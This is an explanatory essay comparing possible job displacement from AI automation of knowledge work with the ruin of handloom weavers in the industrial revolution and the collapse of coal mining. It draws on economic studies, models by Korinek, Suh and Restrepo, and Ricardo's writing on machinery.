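# Would AI automation of knowledge work be as destructive as the industrial revolution and the collapse of coal mining?

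## What is being compared, and the ideas needed to compare it

Automation is the transfer of work from people to machines. In Britain it first affected large numbers of workers in the late eighteenth century, when cotton spinning moved from cottages into factories. Artificial intelligence (AI) now extends it to knowledge work, paid work that mainly involves handling information, such as law, accounting, programming, administration and customer support. Economists disagree about how much harm will follow, but hundreds urged immediate action in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026).

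The harm being compared is displacement, which means losing a job, or most of its pay, because employers get the work done another way or no longer want it. The two earlier cases are the ruin of hand spinning and weaving in the industrial revolution and the collapse of coal mining. Machines replaced the weavers, whereas most of the recent job losses in coal mining happened because a government withdrew its subsidies or a rival fuel became cheaper.

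### The three cases

The textile case runs from about 1770 to 1850. In the early 1700s, spinning 100 pounds of raw cotton into yarn took more than 50,000 hours of work, and by about 1795 machines had cut that to 300 hours, according to figures collected in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024). Cheap yarn set off a boom in weaving, which people still did at home on handlooms, until the power loom ended the boom. Britain had some 240,000 handloom weavers in 1820, and their real wages (pay adjusted for prices) had more than halved since 1806. In *The Past and Future of Work*, Schneider and Vipond (2023) think this period may be the only true precedent for AI, partly because of its scale and partly because inventors set out to replace muscle and dexterity, as they now set out to replace cognition. The point about scale is tentative because nobody has a full count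 of the people the early machines displaced.

Coal mining collapsed more completely in Britain than in the United States. Rud, Simmons and colleagues (2022) report in *Job Displacement Costs of Phasing Out Coal* that more than 200,000 British miners, almost 90 percent of the workforce, lost their jobs between 1980 and 1994. The industry had depended on subsidies, which the government began to withdraw in 1985. American coal employment peaked at over 99,000 in 2011 and fell by more than half in the following decade, mainly because of cheap natural gas, according to *Transitional Costs and the Decline of Coal* (Colmer, Krause and colleagues, 2025). A machine that makes a product cheaper tends to attract buyers, whereas American coal lost buyers to a cheaper fuel. The decline of coal is therefore good evidence of how displacement affects people and their towns, but not of how many jobs automation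 destroys.

Knowledge workers are a far larger group than either. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 164.2 million employed people in October 2026. About 74 million had management, professional and related jobs, and another 16 million worked in office and administrative support. The 74 million include nurses and teachers, so there are fewer than 90 million knowledge workers. Axios reported in *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) that the sectors employing most office staff (finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services) cut jobs on net over three years of solid economic growth. The job losses alone don't show that AI was the cause.

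### Four measures of destructiveness

"Destructive" can mean several things, and a change may be terrible by one measure and mild by another. Four are worth keeping apart:

1. how much each displaced person loses;
2. how long the loss lasts;
3. how many people it hits;
4. whether their children lose too.

Economists often combine the first two into a single figure, the loss in years of pay. For each year, they estimate what a worker would have earned without the displacement and subtract what the worker did earn. They then discount these gaps to the present, add them up and divide by the worker's former annual earnings. The hard part is estimating what the worker would have earned. To do this, Rud and colleagues matched 2,152 displaced British miners with manufacturing workers of similar age, place and past earnings, and followed both groups for fifteen years. The miners lost between four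 and six years of pay. An earlier estimate of the loss from ordinary mass layoffs was about 1.7 years of pay over twenty years.

For American coal, Colmer and colleagues estimate 1.6 years. This is much smaller than the British figure, but the two are not directly comparable, because the American estimate counts only the years from 2012 to 2019 and averages over everyone who had worked full-time in coal before the slump, including people who kept their jobs.

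A single figure also doesn't show how the loss is spread over time. Someone who earns nothing for two years and then recovers completely loses about as much, before discounting, as someone whose pay stays 20 percent down for ten years. But the first person needs a temporary income, while the second has lost a career, or at least the part of it that paid well. British miners suffered both kinds of loss. Their earnings fell by 80 to 90 percent in the first year and were still 20 to 30 percent down after fifteen years.

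Coal was small on the third measure. The British pit closures displaced 200,000 people, roughly one-eightieth of the number now working in American office and administrative support. AI could displace as many people from that group and still leave nearly all of it in work. Counting only the jobs lost in an occupation may also miss people who lose other jobs as a result. *The Local Economic Impact of Coal Mine Closures* (Nason, Scavette and Stephens, 2026) estimates that each coal job lost in Appalachia between 2011 and 2021 led to the loss of one other local job.

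The fourth measure, the effect on the next generation, is the slowest to appear. Researchers have linked job loss to schooling, health and divorce, but effects on the next generation take decades to emerge. Schneider and Vipond give this delay as one reason to study history. There can be no direct evidence yet of how AI will affect the next generation.

### Incumbents and later entrants

Incumbents are the people already in an occupation when automation reaches it. They have put years into that trade, while a young person who starts work after the change can choose another. The children of displaced workers are only part of the next generation.

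Feigenbaum and Gross (2020) observed both groups in the same event in *Answering the Call of Automation*. In 1920 telephone operator was among the most common jobs for young American women. Over the next twenty years AT&T, the dominant telephone company, installed mechanical switching city by city so callers could dial for themselves, eventually covering more than half of the network. When a city changed over, the number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators dropped by 50 to 80 percent and did not recover. Yet the employment rate of young women stayed about the same. Secretarial and restaurant work grew and employed young women who would otherwise have become operators, at similar or slightly lower pay.

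The incumbent operators did worse than the entrants. Feigenbaum and Gross followed operators from one census to the next and compared them with similar working women in cities that still had manual exchanges. Ten years later, the operators in cities with dial service were less likely to be working, and those who were working were more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation. A steady employment rate is therefore weak evidence that nobody lost out. Entrants also fared badly in manufacturing towns and in places where the Depression had cut demand, because too few other jobs appeared there.

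Skills affect how the burden divides between older workers and new entrants. Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar argue in *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions* that where a new technology calls for skills unlike those used in the rest of the economy, older workers rarely move into the jobs that use it, and the labour market adjusts mainly as younger people enter. This adjustment takes about as long as a generation takes to retire. The burden can instead fall on entrants, when a firm shrinks by leaving vacancies unfilled rather than dismissing its current staff.

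### How automation changes the demand for labour

Most jobs are made up of several pieces of work, or tasks. A bookkeeper enters invoices, reconciles accounts and phones customers who have not paid. Software that enters the invoices removes one task and leaves the others. A job's exposure is the share of its tasks that AI is technically able to do or speed up. Exposure does not forecast job loss, because removing a task is only a first step and may not eliminate the job.

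When production becomes cheaper, prices fall and people buy more, which creates work in the tasks machines have not taken over. Related trades may also hire, as handloom weaving did when yarn became cheap. New tasks may also appear, meaning work that did not exist before the technology and that people do better than machines. Acemoglu and Restrepo, in a 2019 article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, argue that new tasks offset the effects of automation. In their account, automation always lowers labour's share of an industry's value added, and it may lower demand for labour even while it raises productivity. New tasks always raise both labour's share and the demand for labour, but they may not come in time. Acemoglu and Johnson find that new tasks did not become widespread in Britain until after about 1850, a generation too late for the weavers of 1820.

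A technology can raise output per worker and still reduce the demand for workers, because employers hire according to what one more worker would add, not average output. Suppose ten clerks at an insurance company settle 100 claims a day each, with enough of a backlog that an eleventh clerk would settle another 100. The company then installs software that settles the routine claims and passes 300 hard ones a day to the staff. If the office now settles 3,000 claims a day with the same ten clerks, average output has tripled. But three clerks can handle the hard claims, so an eleventh would add nothing.

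Average pay can fall across a whole economy even as output per worker rises. Average pay equals average output per worker multiplied by the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital and land. If output per worker rises from 100 to 120 while the labour share drops from 60 to 45 percent, average pay falls from 60 to 54. Economists' standard models often rule this out by assuming a fixed ratio between average output per worker and the output added by one more worker. Acemoglu and Johnson point out that the ratio need not be fixed in theory, and that automation widens the gap between the two.

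### When cheaper output creates jobs

How far lower prices make up for lost tasks depends on demand elasticity, which is the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one percent. *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Bessen 2019) derives the effect on employment from two equations. In a competitive market, the price of a product equals the wage divided by output per worker, and employment equals the quantity sold divided by output per worker. If output per worker rises by one percent and the wage stays the same, the price falls by about one percent and sales rise by about *e* percent, where *e* is the elasticity. Each unit also needs about one percent less labour, so employment changes by about (*e* − 1) percent. It therefore rises when *e* is above one and falls when *e* is below one.

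For a larger change, suppose an industry employs 100 people to make 100 units, labour is its only cost, and automation removes 40 percent of the labour in each unit with machines that are nearly free. The price then also falls by 40 percent. Sales are multiplied by 0.6^(−e) and each unit needs 0.6 times the labour, so employment is multiplied by 0.6^(1−e).

| Demand elasticity | Units sold | People employed | Change in jobs |
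|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 129 | 77 | down 23% |
| 1 | 167 | 100 | none |
| 2 | 278 | 167 | up 67% |

These assumptions favour workers. If labour makes up only half of the cost and the other costs do not change, the same machines cut the price by just 20 percent. With an elasticity of 2, jobs then fall by 6 percent instead of rising by 67 percent, and the elasticity must be about 2.3 to keep employment level. If the firm has no competitors and keeps the whole saving as profit, the price does not change and 40 percent of the jobs are lost.

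Elasticity also falls as a market matures. Bessen estimates, very roughly, that it fell from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995 for American cotton cloth, from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982 for steel, and from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007 for cars. When cloth is expensive, most people own little of it, and each price cut opens up new uses. Once they have enough, further cuts hardly increase sales. The 40 percent saving in the example would have raised cotton employment by 78 percent at the 1810 elasticity and cut it by 39 percent at the 1995 elasticity. Fast technical change is therefore not bad for jobs in itself, but it does make the market saturate sooner.

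Employment can therefore fall in one occupation and rise in another with similar exposure to AI. US government statisticians class both customer service representatives and web developers as very highly exposed, yet they project that by 2035 employment will fall 5 percent for customer service representatives and rise nearly 4 percent for web developers, as the technology news site TechInformed reported in September 2026.

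The arithmetic counts jobs but leaves out who holds them and what they pay. According to Acemoglu and Johnson's figures, total employment in British cotton rose from 274,000 in 1806 to 336,000 in 1820, while the industry's average real wage fell by about half.

It also assumes that people still do part of the work. If machines take over every task in a job, higher sales no longer require more workers, however elastic demand is. Such complete automation has been rare. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, Bessen found only one, elevator operator, that had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation. He expected AI to automate only parts of jobs for another ten or twenty years, because the systems of the late 2010s failed badly at many things people do. After that, he thought, AI might completely replace many more occupations.

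## The view that AI would be more destructive than past automation

Economists and technologists who expect AI to do more harm than earlier machines doubt that complete automation will stay as rare as Bessen found it.

Earlier machines replaced muscle or one narrow skill, and workers could move to jobs that required thinking. When AT&T's mechanical switches replaced telephone operators, many young women became secretaries instead. AI can do much of a secretary's work, and it is affecting accountants, programmers and paralegals in the same few years. A bookkeeper who loses a job to AI and retrains as a paralegal may therefore lose that job to AI too.

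Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, breaks this view into three premises. The first is that within about ten years, AI systems will be able to do the vast majority of tasks in most white-collar professions. The second is that employers will prefer these systems and lay off large numbers of people. The third is that new jobs will not make up for the ones lost. The view requires all three, and history weighs most against the third, because new work did eventually appear after earlier waves of automation. The economic models below are mostly attempts to show why new work might not appear again.

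### The forecasts of Amodei and Ford

The best-known forecast comes from Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. In an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, published on 28 May 2025, he said that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years, which means by May 2030 at the latest.

Amodei repeated the figure for entry-level jobs and the span of one to five years in a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, which moves the end of the forecast to January 2031. The essay also explains why he doubts that new jobs will make up for the loss. In Tawil's summary, earlier technologies improved over decades, affected particular sectors and left people obvious work, such as loading raw materials or operating the machine. AI, by contrast, has improved within a few years and threatens junior staff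 in many fields at once, and many of its weaknesses soon disappear.

Amodei's emphasis has since moved back and forth, as Lichtenberg recounts in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (2026). In May 2026 Amodei said that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, people will do the other 10 percent and become about ten times as productive. That keeps everyone employed only if customers buy ten times as much. In June he returned to the darker view, warning that lasting job loss "may be an intrinsic property of the technology" (Business Today, *We should do everything we can to prevent it*, 2026). Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026), from the same month, makes a similar point about displacement but adds that the company cannot say how much there will be.

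Labour market data did not support his view as of mid-2026. US unemployment was 4.2 percent in June, and Anthropic's own head of economics, Peter McCrory, did not expect AI to raise it noticeably within a year.

Martin Ford, who wrote *Rise of the Robots*, argues that the need to earn a return on their spending will push AI companies to replace workers. In his August 2026 In These Times article, *AI Is Coming for All of Our Jobs*, he notes that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent an estimated $410 billion in 2025 and that AI revenue comes nowhere near justifying such sums. He sees wages as the obvious source of a return, because American workers earn about $18 trillion a year. One start-up, Mechanize, openly aims to automate all human labour. Ford concludes that AI and robotics are "destined to displace human labor" and that society will need a new economic model.

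The incentive is real, but it does not imply mass displacement. AI companies' spending of $410 billion a year is about 2.3 percent of the American wage bill, so they could cover it while most office workers kept their jobs. Ford's argument explains why companies will try to automate office work, but whether they succeed depends on the technology.

Many economists signed an open letter in July 2026 predicting a transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution", according to Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026). But a larger transformation need not be more destructive. Daron Acemoglu signed the letter, and Tawil counts him among those who expect AI's effects to come slowly.

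### Why labour was scarce and might stop being scarce

Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia and the Anthropic Institute, thinks the industrial revolution may be a poor guide because AI could reverse its most important result. *Transformative AI* (Korinek, 2026), his slides for a Bank of England lecture, divides economic history into three ages according to what limited production. Before industry, land was the bottleneck, and workers were dispensable. In the industrial age, firms could build more machines but not more people, so labour became the bottleneck. If AI can do people's work, firms can add labour by adding computers.

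On this account, living standards rose after the industrial revolution because machines needed workers and workers were scarce. *The economics of transformative AI*, a summary of a talk by Korinek, reports his view that no economic law makes technology create jobs, and that it did so in the past because people were the bottleneck.

Korinek expects this reversal from only some forms of AI. In a February 2026 discussion that Wladawsky-Berger (2026) summarizes, he suggested that modest progress in AI would bring disruption much like that of the industrial revolution. His more drastic conclusions concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do every task people can.

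### How wages could rise and then collapse

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, turn this idea into a model. They divide all work into very small tasks and rank them by complexity. They suggest measuring complexity by the computing power, or compute, that a machine needs to do the task. Machines can handle tasks up to some level of complexity, and that level rises over time. Firms can use either machines or people for tasks below that level, but they need people for tasks above it.

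On this view, new tasks may not keep displaced workers employed, because new jobs are new combinations of small, old mental operations. Writing prompts for AI systems is a new job, for example, but it consists of defining a goal, drafting a request, reading the result and judging it, all of which people did long before. Once machines can do these operations, they may be able to do the new job as soon as it appears.

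Because tasks depend on one another, cheap machine work makes the remaining human work more valuable, which raises wages. But displaced workers also crowd into the remaining tasks, which lowers wages. The first effect is stronger early on, and the second later overtakes it.

In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, the economy has ten units of capital for each unit of labour, and tasks depend heavily on one another. Wages rise until machines can do about 80 percent of tasks. They start to fall sharply at around 83 percent, and by the time machines can do 91 percent, wages have fallen by about 85 percent. So few tasks then need people that some workers must compete directly with machines, and workers earn no more than the capital that could replace them.

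In such an economy, no one could tell from years of rising wages whether a collapse was near. This is alarming if the model is right, but it also makes the model hard to test, because rising wages are only weak evidence against it.

Investment pushes wages back up because more capital makes labour scarce again. Wages therefore depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to investment, and Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios for this.

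| Scenario | Tasks left to people | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Shrink by 1% a year and never run out | Rise roughly with output, at about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | None after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | None after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many disappear early, but a long tail remains | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

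Even if people never run out of tasks, wages can collapse when machines take tasks over too fast. With the paper's parameters, this happens if the share of tasks left to people shrinks by more than 18 percent a year. Between 9 and 18 percent, wages keep growing, but faster automation slows their growth. Below 9 percent, faster automation makes wages grow faster. These thresholds are illustrations rather than estimates, since the same parameters imply that a fully automated economy would grow by 18 percent a year.

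Natural resources make the outlook for wages worse. If minerals or other inputs that nobody can produce account for a tenth of income, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual. Wages would fare better if AI sped up research, because rising productivity lifts them along with other incomes.

### The cap on wages

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's economic advisory council, studies the long-run outcome of such an economy. He assumes that computers will eventually be able to do every kind of work if they have enough compute, and that the supply of compute will keep growing. Once computers can do a piece of work, the wage for it cannot stay above the cost of the compute needed to do it.

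Suppose a translator earns $30 an hour, and the computing needed to match an hour of the translator's work costs $2. A client who keeps paying $30 wastes $28, so competition pushes the wage for translation down towards $2 unless translators leave for other work. If someone earning $30 an hour must spend six minutes checking the computer's output, that adds $3 and raises the cap on the translator's wage to $5.

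The cap on pay applies to a task, and workers can switch tasks. If the translator can also interpret in court, and the computing needed to match an hour of interpreting costs $40, the translator's pay is capped at $40 an hour. Restrepo therefore values each skill by the task that would take the most compute to replace. Pay can still settle below the cap if too many translators move into court interpreting.

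People may always do some work. Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it, and gives energy, logistics and science as likely examples. Computers eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, although people may do some of it alongside them. Other work, perhaps including hospitality, crafts and design, is supplementary, meaning that the economy can keep growing without more of it. People may keep supplementary jobs, but only where their pay is too low to make automation worthwhile.

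Labour's share of income then shrinks towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs up to 10^18 operations a second, so all of humanity performs fewer than 10^28. Computers might one day perform 10^54. Wages stop rising with output, but they do not fall to zero, because compute that replaces a worker cannot be used for anything else.

### Whether average wages fall

Korinek and Suh find that wages collapse under full automation, whereas Restrepo proves that total wages end up at least as high as before AGI. He imagines a small cross-section of workers moving to a zone without AI, where they work the old way and produce as much per person as before. If they had been contributing less than that in the AI economy, their move would raise total output. But competitive markets already put everyone where they add most to output, so the average wage in the AI economy must be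 at least as high as the old one.

This is consistent with a $2 cap because prices can fall along with wages. If computers do every kind of work for $2 an hour, anything that takes an hour of work to make also costs about $2, and an hour's pay buys as much as before. If they do only translation at that price, a translator earns $2 an hour but still pays $30 for a haircut. The cap therefore hurts workers most when AI automates only some trades.

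The two models' results differ because only one assumes that people in the zone would need capital from outside. Restrepo's proof starts from an economy in which labour is the only input. In Korinek and Suh's model, much of workers' pay depends on the capital they work with. AI gives that capital many new uses, and its rental price more than triples in their simulation. People in the zone would have to pay the higher price, which would wipe out the extra pay that capital had brought them.

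With Korinek and Suh's starting values, the wage after the collapse is about 64 percent below its initial level and exactly equal to what workers would earn if machines could do nothing. So the two results are compatible, because Restrepo compares the future with a world without machines, while Korinek and Suh compare it with one that already has them. Today's workers rely on machinery, buildings and land, so Korinek and Suh's starting point is more realistic for judging what people could now lose. Restrepo accepts that his proof fails when other inputs are scarce, although he expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy.

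Even if average wages hold up, individual workers can lose heavily. In Restrepo's account, if automation is limited by compute, firms automate gradually as compute becomes cheaper, and workers have time to move to other tasks. Existing workers face more danger if compute is plentiful and software is the limit, because firms then automate a task as soon as someone works out how. Employment in that task drops at once, and wages fall abruptly for people who have no other task to move to.

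### What the extreme case looks like by 2030

These models describe a distant or hypothetical economy, whereas *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) simulates the years to 2030. It does not assign probabilities to its scenarios. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Wages in cognitive jobs are 11.5 percent lower than they would be without AI, while wages in all other jobs are 34 percent higher.

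Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports that unemployment across the whole economy reaches nearly 12 percent in the extreme scenario but only 4.6 percent in the middle one. Of the three scenarios, only the extreme one reaches Amodei's range of 10 to 20 percent.

In the extreme scenario, labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent, but the economy is a third larger than it would be without AI, so total labour income is about the same. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, takes this as evidence that a falling labour share need not make workers poorer. That is true of workers as a group, but much of the money moves from office staff to people such as electricians, and accountants cannot easily become electricians.

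Korinek and colleagues' model probably understates the harm to displaced workers. It assumes that workers who change occupation immediately earn the full wage of the new one, whereas Britain's displaced miners had still not caught up after fifteen years. The model also leaves out rapid progress in robotics, so manual work remains open to displaced workers. If robots improve quickly too, the jobs that displaced office workers move to could also be automated.

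### People and horses

In the early 1980s Wassily Leontief, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1973, predicted that people would lose their role as the most important factor of production, much as horses lost theirs on farms when tractors arrived.

For a long time, new technology increased the demand for horses. Railways carried goods between towns, but horses hauled them to and from the station, so more trains meant more work for horses. Then engines took over both hauling and ploughing, and the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from more than 20 million around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960. Lower horse prices could not prevent this, because once an engine did the work for less than the cost of feed and stabling, owners had little reason to keep even a free horse for work. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages follow a similar path, rising while machines require human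 help and collapsing when they no longer do.

The main reply to the comparison with horses is that people, unlike horses, own assets, buy things and vote. These differences might protect people's living standards, but they do not show that human labour would keep its value.

Owning capital or compute helps because the income that workers lose goes to the owners. This does little for someone whose only asset is a skill, unless ownership spreads. Restrepo suggests that governments could treat compute as a public resource, like land, and share out the returns.

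Buyers can choose to pay for human work. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for jobs that society reserves for people, such as those of priests and judges. They find that enough of these jobs could keep wages growing even when full automation is possible. Restrepo doubts that people would still prefer human work if machines were much better. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if an AI system knew them perfectly, never got tired and was available at any hour.

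Votes matter most, because voters can tax the owners, reserve jobs for people or slow automation down. In Korinek and Suh's model, slower automation brings workers large gains, but the economy loses a growing share of its output. A call-centre worker in Manila who loses a job to an American AI system, however, can't vote on how the United States taxes the company that owns it. Korinek considers income distribution between countries the most severe part of the problem.

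## The view that AI could repeat the harm of the industrial revolution

Most of the handloom weavers whom the power loom ruined could not vote. Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, joint winners of the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, think this lack of power helps explain why the weavers did not share in the gains from the machines. On this view, AI could do great harm long before it can do everything people do, if it automates work as textile machinery did and workers have no means of claiming a share of the gains. Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist at Oxford, interprets the industrial revolution similarly and expects workers who stand to lose from AI to resist it.

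Acemoglu and Johnson argue against what they call the productivity bandwagon, the belief that raising output per worker eventually raises wages. They think workers gain only if the technology increases the demand for labour, most reliably by creating new tasks, and if workers have enough power to claim part of the gains, for example through unions or the vote. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* (2026), a summary of their research, concludes that nothing guarantees workers a share of the gains from AI.

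Power matters because an employer can often pay less than a worker's output is worth. Suppose a worker adds 30 pence a day to a mill's revenue but could earn only 15 pence elsewhere. Both sides gain from any wage between the two, so bargaining decides the wage. If a new machine raises the worker's contribution to 40 pence and nobody else offers more than 15, the mill owner can keep the whole gain. Acemoglu and Johnson report that mill owners had an understanding not to hire workers who had quit a nearby mill, which would have kept outside offers low.

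### How Ricardo changed his mind

David Ricardo, one of the founders of economics, believed until about 1820 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour, and he told the House of Commons so in 1819. He later set out his old reasoning in *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. If machines let the same workers make four times as many stockings and people buy only twice as many, some stocking makers lose their jobs. But the capital that paid them still exists, and Ricardo had thought its owner would use it to employ people on something else. The spinners' experience seemed to support this, since many of them found work in weaving.

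The first edition of Ricardo's *Principles of Political Economy*, in 1817, contained no warning about machinery. The third, in May 1821, added a chapter called "On Machinery", in which Ricardo said his old opinion was a mistake. According to the *Editor's Intro to Principles of Political Economy*, his ally J. R. McCulloch had argued in January 1820 that machinery at first lowers wages, and Ricardo had talked him out of it. McCulloch announced his change of mind in print in March 1821, two months before Ricardo published the opposite view. McCulloch complained bitterly, and Ricardo replied that the new conclusions were as demonstrable as geometry.

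Acemoglu and Johnson think events probably changed Ricardo's mind. Power looms were spreading, weavers were protesting, and from 1819 he sat on a parliamentary committee on poor relief, where he heard how little many workers earned. The editor's introduction suggests that argument changed his mind. In the autumn of 1820 Ricardo was writing notes on a book by Thomas Malthus that dealt with machinery, and he later told a friend, Mallet, that an objection Mallet raised at dinner had made him reconsider. The dates favour argument as the immediate cause, because the weavers' wages had already collapsed when Ricardo contradicted McCulloch in 1820, and he apparently held his old view until the end of November. The chapter is therefore better read as theory than as evidence of what happened to the weavers.

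### The machine that shrinks the wage fund

In Ricardo's example, a capitalist farms and makes other necessities. He has £20,000 of capital, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools. The other £13,000 is a stock of food and goods that supports his workers over the year. The workers produce food and goods worth £15,000. This replaces the stock and leaves a profit of £2,000 (10 percent of his capital), which he spends on himself.

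One year he sets half of the workers to build a machine. He pays the usual £13,000 in wages, but at the end of the year he has only £7,500 of food and goods, plus a machine worth £7,500. After taking his usual £2,000 he has £5,500 left for wages.

| | Before | While workers build the machine | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages paid | £13,000 | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Food and goods produced | £15,000 | £7,500 | £7,500 |
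| Owner's profit | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |

The owner's buildings, machine and wage fund still add up to £20,000. His profit is the same in money and buys more, because machinery makes goods cheaper. But if each worker costs £50 a year, he now employs 110 people instead of 260. Wages come out of the previous year's output, and the part of that output that is a machine cannot feed workers. Ricardo had assumed that a country's total output must rise whenever its owners' income did. The example shows that owners can do as well as before, or better, while output halves. He concluded that workers were right to think machinery often harmed them.

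The figures work only under special assumptions. Freni and Salvadori (2016) show in *Ricardo on Machinery* that the figures are exactly right if, for instance, the machine is useful only on land better than the poorest in cultivation. They do not conclude that such harm is rare, because the assumptions serve mainly to isolate the effect.

A bigger problem with applying the example to the weavers is that it requires total output to fall, whereas the cotton industry grew from about 1 percent of the British economy in the early 1780s to 7 or 8 percent by 1811–1813. Another case in the same chapter fits better. A farmer with a hundred men finds that the food of fifty could instead keep horses, which would produce more. Output and profit both rise, but the fifty men lose their jobs unless the increase is large enough to employ them as well. Horses, like power looms, take over the work the men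 did. Ricardo wrote in a letter of June 1821 that if machinery could do all the work, there would be no demand for labour.

### Whether Ricardo thought the harm would last

Ricardo gave reasons for optimism in the same chapter. Cheaper goods let the owner live as well as before on less money, so he can save more and hire with the savings. Ricardo expected these savings to soon exceed the output lost at first. He added that, in practice, inventions arrive gradually and mostly affect how owners invest new savings, so they seldom divert existing capital from wages. He also opposed discouraging machinery, because capital would then go abroad and employ nobody at home.

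How long "soon" might be depends on how much the owner saves. If the owner in the example put £500 of his £2,000 into wages each year, restoring the missing £7,500 would take fifteen years, or about ten if he also reinvested the profit on those savings. Spending can also replace lost wages. In Freni and Salvadori's reconstruction, landlords collect the gain from the machine as higher rent. If they spend £8,250 of extra rent a year on something that workers make by hand, £7,500 replaces the lost wages and the rest goes to those workers' employers as profit.

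Economists have disagreed about the chapter ever since. Hollander (2019), in *Retrospectives*, notes that Malthus and McCulloch took it to support workers' opposition to machines, while John Stuart Mill and John Hicks thought it answered that opposition. The passages on saving make the chapter hard to read as a forecast of permanent harm. But Ricardo also thought that owners would put a growing share of their capital into machinery, so demand for labour would rise more slowly than capital. A worker of forty also might not recover from a slump of ten or fifteen years.

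### Factory discipline and the law

Ricardo wrote mostly about jobs and pay, so Acemoglu and Johnson use the historian E. P. Thompson's 1960s book *The Making of the English Working Class* to describe what work was like. Weavers who worked at home had decided when to work and how hard. They thought of themselves as selling cloth rather than labour, and a family could work, talk and eat together around the loom. In the factory, an overseer set the pace, the hours were long and monotonous, and the air was often unhealthy. Thompson wrote that a man who entered the mill fell in status to "a servant or a 'hand'", however poor he had been before.

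This harm fell on people who had jobs, so a count of displaced workers doesn't include it. It may also have lowered pay. Power looms needed less skill, and mill owners could staff them with women and children, whom they could pay less and found easier to control. The weavers' reluctance to leave their handlooms for better-paid mill work probably came partly from how much they valued independence, as some historians argue, but the mills also had few jobs for them before the 1820s.

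Workers had little political power to change any of this. Fewer than 10 percent of adult men could vote before 1832. The law barred workers from combining to bargain over wages, but nobody enforced it against employers who did the same. In August 1819, perhaps 60,000 people gathered in Manchester to demand political reform. Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?* reports that cavalry charged the crowd, killing up to 18 people and injuring hundreds, in what became known as the Peterloo Massacre.

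### What changed, and when

Acemoglu and Johnson write that conditions for workers began to improve in about 1850. Railways and heavy industry created new tasks, and manufacturers began to hire more people for design, repair, maintenance and clerical jobs. American methods based on standard parts made unskilled workers more productive. Over the same period, more men gained the vote and unions won the right to negotiate.

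If new tasks and political power caused the recovery, they should have come before it, or at least alongside it.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 1824–1825 | Parliament repeals the ban on unions, then restricts what they may do |
| 1830 | The Liverpool and Manchester Railway opens |
| 1832 | Manchester gains seats in Parliament, but most workers still cannot vote |
| 1833 | The Factory Act limits child labour and sends in inspectors |
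| Mid to late 1830s | Average real wages begin a steady rise |
| 1840s | Parliament repeals the Corn Laws, which had kept food dear |
| About 1850 | New tasks become widespread, and real pay in cotton factories starts to improve |
| 1867 | Many urban working men gain the vote |
| 1871 | Unions gain secure legal status |

Workers gained the vote about thirty years too late to have started the rise in average wages. The Factory Act came at the right time, but it regulated children's work and gave adults no new bargaining power. New tasks fit the timing somewhat better, since railway building began just before wages started to rise. But a few lines can hardly have raised pay across the country, and new tasks were not common until more than a decade later. The pay of cotton factory workers, which hardly improved between 1820 and 1850, fits Acemoglu and Johnson's date much better than average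 wages do.

The earlier boom in handloom weaving is also hard to reconcile with the claim that workers need political power. Weavers did well between about 1780 and 1800, when few of them could vote, because cheap yarn had made them scarce. Acemoglu and Johnson could reply that weavers who owned their looms and could choose between merchants had bargaining power. Even so, strong demand seems to have been enough to raise pay, whereas political power may not be enough without it. The economist Paul Ormerod writes in *Warnings on AI from the Industrial Revolution* that Oldham's magistrates were so afraid of militant workers in the 1820s that in practice they did what the workers demanded. This gave workers considerable local power, but it could not increase demand for handwoven cloth.

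War had raised grain prices, harvests were poor, and the population was growing faster than ever before, all of which would have held living standards down even without machines. The timing therefore moderately supports the idea that workers needed new kinds of work, but gives little support to the idea that reform started the recovery. Reform may still explain why later gains spread so widely and why factories became less brutal.

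### Automate or assist, monitor or empower

Acemoglu and Johnson think none of this was inevitable. Mill owners could have run factories with shorter hours, and inventors could have worked more on machines that gave people new things to do. They see two similar choices with AI. Firms can use it to replace people or to help them do work they could not do before. Firms can also use it to watch staff or to give them better information and more say.

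Knowable Magazine gives examples of AI assisting workers. In one study, health workers with no experience of lung ultrasound took good images with the help of an AI tool. Heating and cooling technicians use AI to diagnose faults that might once have required a call to an expert. David Autor, an economist at MIT, hopes that such tools could bring back well-paid work for people without a four-year degree. The technicians gain, but the experts get fewer calls, so whether such a tool creates work overall depends on how much more of the service people buy when its price falls.

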